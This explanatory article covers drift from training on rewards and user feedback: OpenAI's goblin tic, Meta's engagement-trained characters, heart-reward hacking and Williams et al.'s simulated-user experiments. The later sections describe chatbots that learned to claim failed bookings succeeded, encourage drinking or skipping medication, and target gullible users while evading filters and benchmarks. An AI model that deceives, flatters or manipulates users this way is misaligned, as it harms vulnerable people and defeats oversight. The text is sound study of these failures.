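After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI let users choose between several personalities for ChatGPT. Training for one of them, called Nerdy, left later models with a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The public mocked GPT-4o's flattery within two days, whereas mentions of goblins increased over several versions before OpenAI worked out why.

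### How OpenAI noticed

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics because users had complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. In this first count, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, which was reasonable at the time. A 175% rise could, for example, take a word from 4 in every 100,000 answers to 11, which few users would notice. OpenAI has published only relative increases, so the real rates are unknown. An occasional goblin in a metaphor is also harmless. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. They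 point out that identifying one takes repeated observations, so a person reading a single answer can't tell a tic from a joke.

With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, the increase was bigger, and both staff and users noticed it. OpenAI began a second investigation.

### Tracing the habit to one reward

The investigators first looked at where the word "goblin" appeared. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of the word, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had picked up an internet fashion.

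Some whimsy was to be expected, because Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". People who choose such a personality may also ask about fantasy games more often. The clustering therefore linked the habit to Nerdy but did not show that training caused it.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine the training itself by comparing answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

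Both sets of answers were to the same tasks, so users' interest in fantasy games can't explain this result. But the comparison doesn't show whether the signal rewarded the words themselves or the playfulness that OpenAI wanted it to reward, since an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. The effect on the model is much the same either way, because training makes the features of high-scoring answers more likely, including incidental ones.

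A third of the creature mentions still came from conversations without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the absolute increase without the prompt may have been tiny. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 4%, the rate without it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.08%. But OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so the parallel rise is its best evidence that the habit had spread from there. Repeating the training without that reward would be a firmer test, but OpenAI reports no such run.

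### Why a reward can spread beyond its setting

The same model answers under every personality prompt, so training that adjusts it for Nerdy conversations can also change its answers in others.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such a habit spreads. They trained two small open models on thousands of answers that mentioned goblins, always under the same system prompt, then counted goblins under other prompts. They did this with 15 different prompts and repeated the experiment with three other behaviours, including sycophancy.

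How far the habit spread depended heavily on the system prompt used in training. When one of the models learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Habits learned under a more unusual persona tended to stay confined to that persona. The researchers measured how unusual a prompt was by comparing the model's internal activity under that prompt with its activity under no system prompt. The more similar the activity, the further the habit spread, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default character that influences every persona it adopts, so training that changes the default affects all the personas, while training that changes only one persona doesn't affect the others.

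This evidence suggests that the habit of mentioning goblins should have stayed confined to the Nerdy prompt. One of the 15 prompts was nearly identical to the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and a model trained under it mentioned goblins at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher with that prompt than without it.

A model's earlier training can change this. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit without a system prompt, then taught it again with one. They averaged the results over three such prompts.

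| Training | Answers with goblins under the training prompt | Answers with goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under that prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under that prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0% in the last row was already present after the first round of training. But the second round added more than 20 points under prompts it had not used, whereas the same training in a fresh model left goblins at 0.4% under those prompts. Training under one prompt seems to strengthen a habit everywhere if the model already has it by default.

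Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which says the goblins may have started before GPT-5.1. The Nerdy reward would then have strengthened a faint habit the model already had. This is a guess, and the percentages don't apply to ChatGPT, because the experiments used much smaller models. Those models also learned by imitating answers that all contained a goblin, while OpenAI's model learned from a reward that only tended to favor answers with goblins.

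Zhao and colleagues also contained the habit by penalising the model during training for changing how it answered when it had no system prompt. In the "helpful assistant" experiment, this cut the share of goblin answers under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, and the model still learned the habit under the training prompt.

### How one version passes a habit to the next

The habit spread from Nerdy conversations to others during the training of a single model. OpenAI also describes how a habit can pass from one version to the next and grow in the process.

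Developers take some of the example answers they use early in post-training from existing models. Suppose a reward for playfulness favours some answers that happen to mention goblins. The model then produces more answers that mention goblins. If developers use some of those answers as examples, the model learns that goblins are a normal part of a good answer, and is more likely to mention them when the next round of rewards begins.

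Even a slight preference can compound in this way. Imagine that 1% of a model's answers mention a creature, and that developers keep the best-scoring half of all its answers as examples. Neutral scoring would keep half of the creature answers, but if a small bias towards playfulness keeps 60% of them, creatures will appear in 1.2% of the examples. If each new version copies the rate in its examples and the same bias applies each time, the rate reaches about 2.5% after five rounds. Someone comparing one version with the next would see little change.

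When OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, it found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were justified, a difference that a simple word count would not have shown.

The examples fit OpenAI's account of the loop, but they don't show how much the loop contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected it directly. The two routes may have reinforced each other. If developers reuse Nerdy answers as examples without the Nerdy prompt, they teach the habit as default behaviour. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, it spread most easily under that condition. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed the prompt.

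### Removing the cause while GPT-5.5 was in training

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI had withdrawn the personality's prompt, which accounted for two-thirds of the goblin mentions, but had not changed the model itself, so users of other personalities could still see them.

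OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data. These measures deal with the cause, but only in models trained afterwards, and GPT-5.5's training had already begun. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

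OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the Codex prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. It had also added a prompt instruction as a stopgap during the GPT-4o incident. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the Codex instruction appears in a document OpenAI posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The instruction discourages the words but leaves the tendency in the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who like the goblins.

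The next version, GPT-5.6, came out in July. 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), a Chinese article on its launch, reports that an OpenAI researcher announced that the new model had fixed the problem and would mention goblins only in moderation, where they were cute or appropriate. The article gives no figures to support this.

OpenAI therefore reached a model it considered fixed about four months after retiring Nerdy and about eight months after the first count. Much of the second delay arose because training a new version takes a long time and starts with the rewards and examples available at that point, so a fault discovered halfway through can still reach the public. If OpenAI had investigated further in November, it might have found the cause before it began training GPT-5.5.

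Restoring an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would have been a poor alternative. Mentions of goblins had been increasing since at least GPT-5.1, so going back that far would have meant giving up every improvement since.

### A habit that was easy to count

The GPT-5 models' habit of mentioning goblins resembles a therapist's habit of postponing a difficult task, which becomes visible only when somebody counts the postponements over several months. No single mention of a goblin was worth a complaint, and OpenAI saw the trend only by counting the word across versions.

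OpenAI was also lucky that the habit involved one unusual word. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the goblins are the paperclips*, argues that anyone could find this habit with a text search, and that most side effects of a reward would be harder to see. A model might gradually become more confident, use its tools more often, or frame ambiguous questions differently. The post doesn't show that such changes are common, but OpenAI's experience gives some reason to worry about missing them, since its first check covered goblins only because a researcher had happened to see a few.

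The goblin habit was a drift in style. OpenAI had wanted playfulness in one personality and got mentions of creatures in all of them, but it reports no sign that the models' values changed too. Counting words could not have revealed such a change. To detect sycophancy, for example, researchers have to compare what a model endorsed with what the situation justified, as Wu and colleagues explain.

But a change in values could spread the same way. Zhao and colleagues trained models to praise users who had correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers, then tested the models on users who had got it wrong. Models trained under one prompt confirmed the wrong answer 67.1% of the time under that prompt and 46.1% under others. The behavior carried over to other prompts much more than the goblins did after the same kind of training, although the models may already have confirmed some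 wrong answers before training.

Training for style can also affect accuracy. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes matter, and they agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall.

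## Meta's chatbots retrained on users' reactions

ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins were side effects of training for other things, but Meta set out to increase engagement with its social chatbots, meaning how often and how much people used them. People can create these AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and chat with them for company or entertainment. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind the characters to increase engagement.

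A version of the chatbots would have drifted if its characters stopped matching the descriptions their creators had written, or if it broke the safety rules for Meta's Llama models. Greater use alone did not count as drift, because engagement was the goal.

### One turn of the cycle

Meta built 15 versions between early 2024 and spring 2025, starting from a Llama model. It tested the first seven mostly in-house, launched the product in July 2024, and then released eight more, one every three to six weeks. Each round had five steps.

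1. Meta collects recent conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and balances the sample. No single character may supply more than 3% of it.
2. Annotators compare pairs of answers and pick the more engaging one. In separate chats, they challenge characters to see whether they keep to their descriptions, and rewrite answers where necessary.
3. Engineers train a preference model to predict the annotators' choices, and user-signal models to predict how users will react.
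4. They retrain the chatbot. First they generate several answers to each message and keep the best-scoring one as an example if its score is high enough, a method called rejection sampling. Later they use reinforcement learning, with the preference model's score as the reward.
5. After offline checks, they run a week-long A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the current one. Conversations with the released version supply the next round.

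Meta has to keep updating the preference model. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the latest pairs in its own data, but on only 57.2% of October's, where guessing would give 50%. The reward therefore changes along with the chatbot. Meta kept the annotators' guidelines nearly constant, which helps limit drift. It also penalised the chatbot for moving away from a reference model during reinforcement learning. But the reference was a running average that included newer checkpoints as training went on, so the penalty slowed change more than it limited how far the chatbot could move overall.

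### What the engagement figures show

Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in the test period on which people used the characters. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them at least once. The table shows the change in each measure in each A/B test, with changes that differ reliably from zero in bold. The last two columns show how often the preference model favoured the new version's answers over the previous version's.

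| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on users' conversations | Preferred on internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | **+1.7%** | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | **+2.1%** | **+3.8%** | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | **+4.5%** | **+18.2%** | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.1% | **−2.9%** | 70.7% | 43.7% |
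| 13 (January 2025) | **+2.1%** | **+19.4%** | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | **+8.8%** | **+11.2%** | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% | **+5.0%** | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions increased engagement. That is true of each measure separately, but only six versions improved on both. Some of the gain came from new features. Version 9 introduced images on request, which accounted for all of that version's 1.7% increase in breadth.

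An average also doesn't show whether everyone is using the characters more or only a few people are. Suppose 100 people send 20 messages each. Depth rises by 10% if everyone sends two more, but also if five people go from 20 messages to 60 and the rest send the same number as before. The second case might be a reason for concern, and we can't tell from the published figures which one happened.

Version 12 clearly failed, because people used it less even though the preference model strongly favoured its answers on users' conversations. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited weaknesses in the preference model, and they now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning. They say that later versions kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the last two columns looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points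 for version 12 and 11 for version 14, but this is based on only one failure.

The A/B test revealed this problem because it measured how much people used the chatbot, while the reward was based on annotators' preferences. In the case of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o, users' approval had influenced both the training and the result of the test.

### Instructions, safety and verbal tics

Characters became much better at keeping to their descriptions. In mildly adversarial chats, the share of answers that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Nearly all of this improvement came before the public launch, so it is weak evidence about the effect of training on the public's reactions.

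On IFEval, a general test of following instructions, the score rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7. The ordinary Llama model that Meta uses for comparison scores 87.5%, so the rise may largely have restored an ability that earlier training had damaged. Coding ability did not recover. On one coding test, the ordinary model scores 86.0%, while version 7 scored 66.6% and version 14 scored 55.8%. This loss was unintended, though people chatting with a fictional character may never notice it.

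The safety figures cover only false refusals, in which the chatbot turns down a harmless request. The rate fell from 19.6% to 14.6% on internal conversations over the 15 versions. Nie and colleagues say that every released model passed automated checks and adversarial testing, but they don't report how often the models gave harmful answers. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot also became more willing to do things it should have refused.

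The chatbots' answers also became more positive and less preachy, which Meta counted as progress. Users may welcome both changes in a companion, but a sycophantic model would also score well on these measures, and Nie and colleagues report no test for sycophancy.

Meta's engineers looked systematically for verbal tics like ChatGPT's references to goblins. At one point "OMG" appeared in about 4% of answers and "mind blown" in about 3%. Cleaning the training data cut repetitive phrases by 60%. Such habits can grow even when they don't affect the reward. In one experiment, the engineers hid all emojis from the preference model, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

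### Turning a reaction into a reward

Most users never react to an answer, so developers train a user-signal model to predict reactions. This classifier learns from past conversations in which each answer is labeled 1 if a particular reaction followed, such as an emoji or a request to regenerate the answer, and 0 if it did not. Given a new conversation and a possible answer, the model estimates the probability of that reaction. Developers can then use this probability as a reward for answers that no user has seen.

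Nie and colleagues tried models for five signals from users: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Only the models for continuing and for a thumbs-up worked consistently, but the researchers found even these unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

According to Nie and colleagues, users often ignore a useful clarifying question and give their thumbs-up to the final answer, so the classifier that predicts their reactions favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a chat, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the classifier favours flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. The classifier can also predict a reaction without judging the answer. It can use the topic, since romantic role-play and image requests attract different proportions of positive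 reactions, or the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Meta therefore used the two signals only to help rank candidate answers in rejection sampling. Nie and colleagues say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open question. Relying on annotators avoids some of the noise but still pushes the model towards engagement, because they are also asked which answer is more engaging.

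### Hearts and goodbyes

Another Meta team, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), had used a reaction as a direct reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They worked on Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, where users can press on an answer to add a heart. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets one. They trained a classifier on a million examples to predict hearts. Across ten earlier models, the classifier's average score for each model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that the model received in live tests.

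They then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three had a reward for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and one for safety, weighted 0.3. The versions differed in the weight given to the predicted heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
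| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

It also began to say goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

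Han and colleagues limited the problem mainly by lowering the heart's weight. The helpfulness and safety rewards also counteracted the heart's influence, and a penalty discouraged the chatbot from moving too far from the original model. At a weight of 0.1 they saw no repeated goodbyes, but the habit had not disappeared. The lower weight still produced about three-fifths of the increase in "bye", with about a third of the gain in hearts. Both retrained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

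Han and colleagues suggest counting heart reactions only when the helpfulness score is already high. This might discourage the chatbot from saying goodbye in the middle of a chat while still allowing it at the end, but they did not test the idea.

The other rewards did not fully protect safety either. People seldom react to a refusal with a heart, even when the refusal is justified, so the classifier tended to penalise refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, and the share of unsafe answers rose by more than a percentage point despite the safety reward. The classifier was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it could give a high score to a cheerful but false answer.

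### Learning from what users say next

A heart shows that someone liked an answer but not why. A correction is more informative and more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified users' messages in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% repeated the same request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, and only 1.25% were praise.

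Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the user's comment, then trained it to prefer the new version. The model's win rate in evaluations based on real users' requests rose by 23.4 points when a reward model filtered out poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. Some users give harmful feedback or contradict their own earlier requests. The experiment used a fixed set of conversations, so it can't show what would happen if a live chatbot kept learning this way.

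Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a rewrite. Their method compares how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or part of one) before and after it sees the user's next message. The training signal is

log (probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it).

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence, and complains. The model originally gave one of the extra words a probability of 0.4, but gives it 0.1 when the complaint is included in its input. The signal for that word is log(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or about −1.4, so training makes the word less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are usually similar and training changes little.

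After training on 14,000 real conversations, all four models tested improved on general measures of chat quality and following instructions. One smaller model's score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%, and a larger model lost 0.6 points when the conversations had not been selected for useful feedback. In a separate test, a simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. This is useful if someone now wants longer answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in the same way, because the method can't distinguish well-meant corrections from malicious ones.

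Liu, Zhang and Choi found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) that using the content of feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that updates personal assistants while people use them, drawing on repeated questions and corrections as well as explicit feedback.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion tool at Tencent on the code that programmers finally left in place. Programmers then accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%.

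Users' thanks can be a much less reliable training signal than finished code. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained very small models every night on tasks that seemed to have pleased simulated users. One version counted polite thanks for a failed attempt as success, and three of its five runs collapsed. In a customer-service test, the customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The system classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it learned from were failures for which customers had thanked it.

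### Satisfaction, recovery and longer-term interests

A therapy service that tracked only clients' satisfaction would correct a therapist who was cold or always late. One that tracked recovery, for example through symptom questionnaires, might instead correct a therapist whose sessions were pleasant but left clients no better. Cursor tracks rough equivalents of both measures for its coding model. Jackson and colleagues report that retraining reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and increased the share of edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28%.

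Meta's measures are of the first kind. Nie and colleagues describe the characters as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but report no measure of whether users became less lonely or felt better. Han and colleagues checked whether people who gave more hearts on their first day were still using Meta AI in their second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of answers given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But people who liked the chatbot from the start would probably both give more hearts and come back. As with the flattering GPT-4o, coming back is also not evidence that users benefited. The researchers leave it to future work to train for long-term measures such as trust.

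A four-week trial suggests that the omission matters. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model that sought a personal relationship to different degrees. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

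Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people with the relationship-avoiding versions, and the difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, but their emotional and social health was no better than the other group's. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. If one of them sent more messages, that could be a sign of dependence, but it would count as a success on Meta's depth measure.

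The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how a preference measured early can mislead. Meta's A/B tests lasted seven days, long enough to record the initial appeal of a warmer character but probably too short to show it wearing off. However, the trial did not test Meta's characters, and its participants followed a schedule instead of chatting whenever they liked.

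## Experiments that train models on users' approval

Researchers who simulate users can test whether a chatbot treats a few people much worse than everyone else, because they decide which users will reward bad answers. Meta's engagement figures can't show this because they are averages. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Training on simulated approval taught the model to encourage harmful behaviour, and it could learn to do so only with the users who would reward it.

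### Four settings with simulated users

Williams and colleagues used another language model to write roughly 130,000 opening situations, such as a man who wants to quit smoking but fears losing his edge at work. They then trained the chatbot in rounds of four steps each.

1. The chatbot talks to a fresh batch of simulated users, for one or two exchanges each.
2. A language model playing the user rates the answers from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the model considers each one. A 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6, for example, give a score of 7.2.
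3. The researchers count the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes 10 of each, and they ignore the other 140.
4. They train the chatbot to make answers like those in the best conversations more likely and answers like those in the worst less likely. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

Training continued until users' satisfaction stopped rising. Approval was almost the only reward, whereas OpenAI combined it with other signals in the GPT-4o update. In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that favoured harmful or dishonest answers.

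| Setting | What users rewarded | How the chatbot's answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling | From almost no harmful answers to encouraging the habit and leaving out its risks |
| Bookings | Good news, although the booking system had failed and users could not see the error | From admitting the error to claiming success, or casting doubt on the user's plan |
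| Advice on actions | Encouragement to take a risk, such as skipping medication, that then felt good | From occasional harmful answers to playing down the dangers, so that users took the risk far more often |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | From frequent agreement to strong agreement with even the most extreme views |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because the method can only reinforce answers that the chatbot produces, and a safety-trained chatbot seldom produces harmful ones. The harmful behavior may have built up from small differences between answers. If users slightly prefer an answer with one warning to an answer with three, training on that preference makes the next round's answers a little more indulgent, and users can then choose among those.

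Some of the behaviour also carried over to new settings. The model that had trained only on advice consistently lied about bookings.

### When only 2% of users reward harmful answers

Many people who talk about a drinking problem would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-like conversations with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to answers that approved of their harmful behaviour, while the others preferred answers that were kind but set limits. The chatbot could read short notes about each user, similar to those from ChatGPT's memory feature, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

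In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll (2024) reports that the chatbot learned to give harmful answers to gameable users even when they were only 2% of all users. With the other 98%, it behaved appropriately or much as it had before training.

The researchers illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. Both versions sent the same message asking for help with his anger. When the notes described Mateo as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the chatbot encouraged him to do so. When they described him as believing the chatbot is never wrong, it blamed his "weak and incompetent" staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

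An average over all users can hide this completely. The table counts the people who get a harmful answer in an invented example where a chatbot has 1,000 users, 20 of them gameable.

| | 20 gameable users | 980 other users | All 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 29 | 30 (3%) |
| After training | 20 | 0 | 20 (2%) |

The average rate of harm falls by a third, even though the rate among gameable users rises from 5% to 100%. An A/B test that measured satisfaction would also show an improvement, because both groups now get the kind of answer they like.

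An average adherence score has the same weakness. A therapist might weigh 49 of her 50 patients but skip the one who begs hardest not to be weighed. She would score 98% on that task, although the patient she skipped may have needed weighing the most.

### How the chatbot recognises gameable users

Describing a user as gullible gives the chatbot a strong hint, so the researchers tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one test the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster than with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first.

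Other tests removed the notes. The chatbot had trouble telling gameable users from others when their opening messages differed only subtly, but did better once it had seen the user's reply. When users were hard to tell apart, 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users were harmful. Poor targeting therefore exposes more people to harm, but also makes the harm easier to see in an average across all users.

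In the 2025 version of their paper, Williams and colleagues say that targeting depends partly on how easy gameable users are to identify. Suppose a harmful answer gains one point with a gameable user and loses one point with anyone else. Giving that answer raises the chatbot's expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the chatbot needs a cue that is about 50 times as common among them as among other users. The notes in the 2% experiment provided such a cue because the researchers had written different traits for the two groups. They tested subtler cues only where half of the users were gameable, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot could identify a rare group from subtle cues.

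A real chatbot might still be able to tell which users are gameable, since long conversations and stored memories can reveal a great deal about a person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of gameable users in the training data matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training data. If 2% of a service's 100 million users were gameable, the model would have two million of them to learn from, which is plenty.

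Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. This is an advantage of Meta's decision to rely mainly on annotators when retraining its characters.

### Adding safety training

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding publicly available safety data to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples in every round of training. The safety data contain examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. Harm fell slightly in some settings, but the method had little effect in the therapy-like conversations, even when safety data made up to 75% of the training material.

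One likely reason is that the safety data and the users' feedback covered different situations. A model can learn both to refuse dangerous requests and to encourage a gambler who wants reassurance. The extra training did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) returns to this question in three of the four settings, leaving out bookings. The original users in the advice and political settings were all gameable, so the new study added others who were not. It also used more natural cues, such as how strongly a request for advice seemed to seek approval. Safety training affected how much harmful behaviour emerged, but whether it increased or reduced that behaviour depended on the design of the setting. This supports the earlier warning against assuming that more safety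 training always helps.

### Filtering the examples with a judge model

The other safeguard was a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, even if the user had liked them, before each round of training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions. One gave GPT-4o-mini a set of written principles, another had it rate harm on a five-point scale, and a third used the rejected answers as examples of what not to do.

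Filtering often reduced harm and worked better than adding safety data. It helped somewhat in the therapy-like conversations but only a little with bookings, and no version was clearly best.

With bookings, the filter also changed how the chatbot deceived users. In one example, a man wants a film festival pass but worries that the subtitles will tire him, and the booking system returns an error. After ordinary training on approval, the chatbot invented details of the pass as though the system had worked. After training with the filter, it stopped lying about the system, agreed that subtitles can be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. The man might never find out that the system had failed, whereas he would discover a false confirmation when he arrived without a ticket.

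The judge let many of the subtler answers through, even though it could see the error message and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The same happened with advice on actions.

The filter failed for a different reason in the therapy-like and political conversations. It removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful answers. The researchers suspect that it extrapolated from the examples that remained. Suppose users consistently prefer "you deserve a night off" to "please call your sponsor", and the judge considers both acceptable. Training on many such choices teaches the chatbot that more indulgence earns more approval, and it may then become more indulgent than any example it has seen. If this explanation is right, a developer would have to check the overall direction of users' preferences as well as remove bad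 examples.

Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole. A filter blocks one way of winning undeserved approval, but the reward still reinforces any other way that gets past it.

### Tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through three public tests. One measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether its feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution becomes kinder or harsher depending on what the user thinks of the work. The last measures how often the model completes a sentence with abusive text. Lower scores are better on all three.

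| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-like talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-like talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-like talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

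In the two settings where the chatbot learned to agree with every user, the first sycophancy score rose by at least half. But the model that lied about bookings had the same scores as before, and the model that played down danger scored as less sycophantic. The model that targeted 2% of users also scored slightly better than the untrained one, but the test questions contained none of the notes that set off its harmful answers.

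A reader of the LessWrong post suggested rerunning the tests with a gameable user's notes included. The researchers expected this to reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity, though probably not all of the harmful behaviour. A developer would also need to know which notes to include, and an arbitrary cue such as a favourite colour would be hard to guess.

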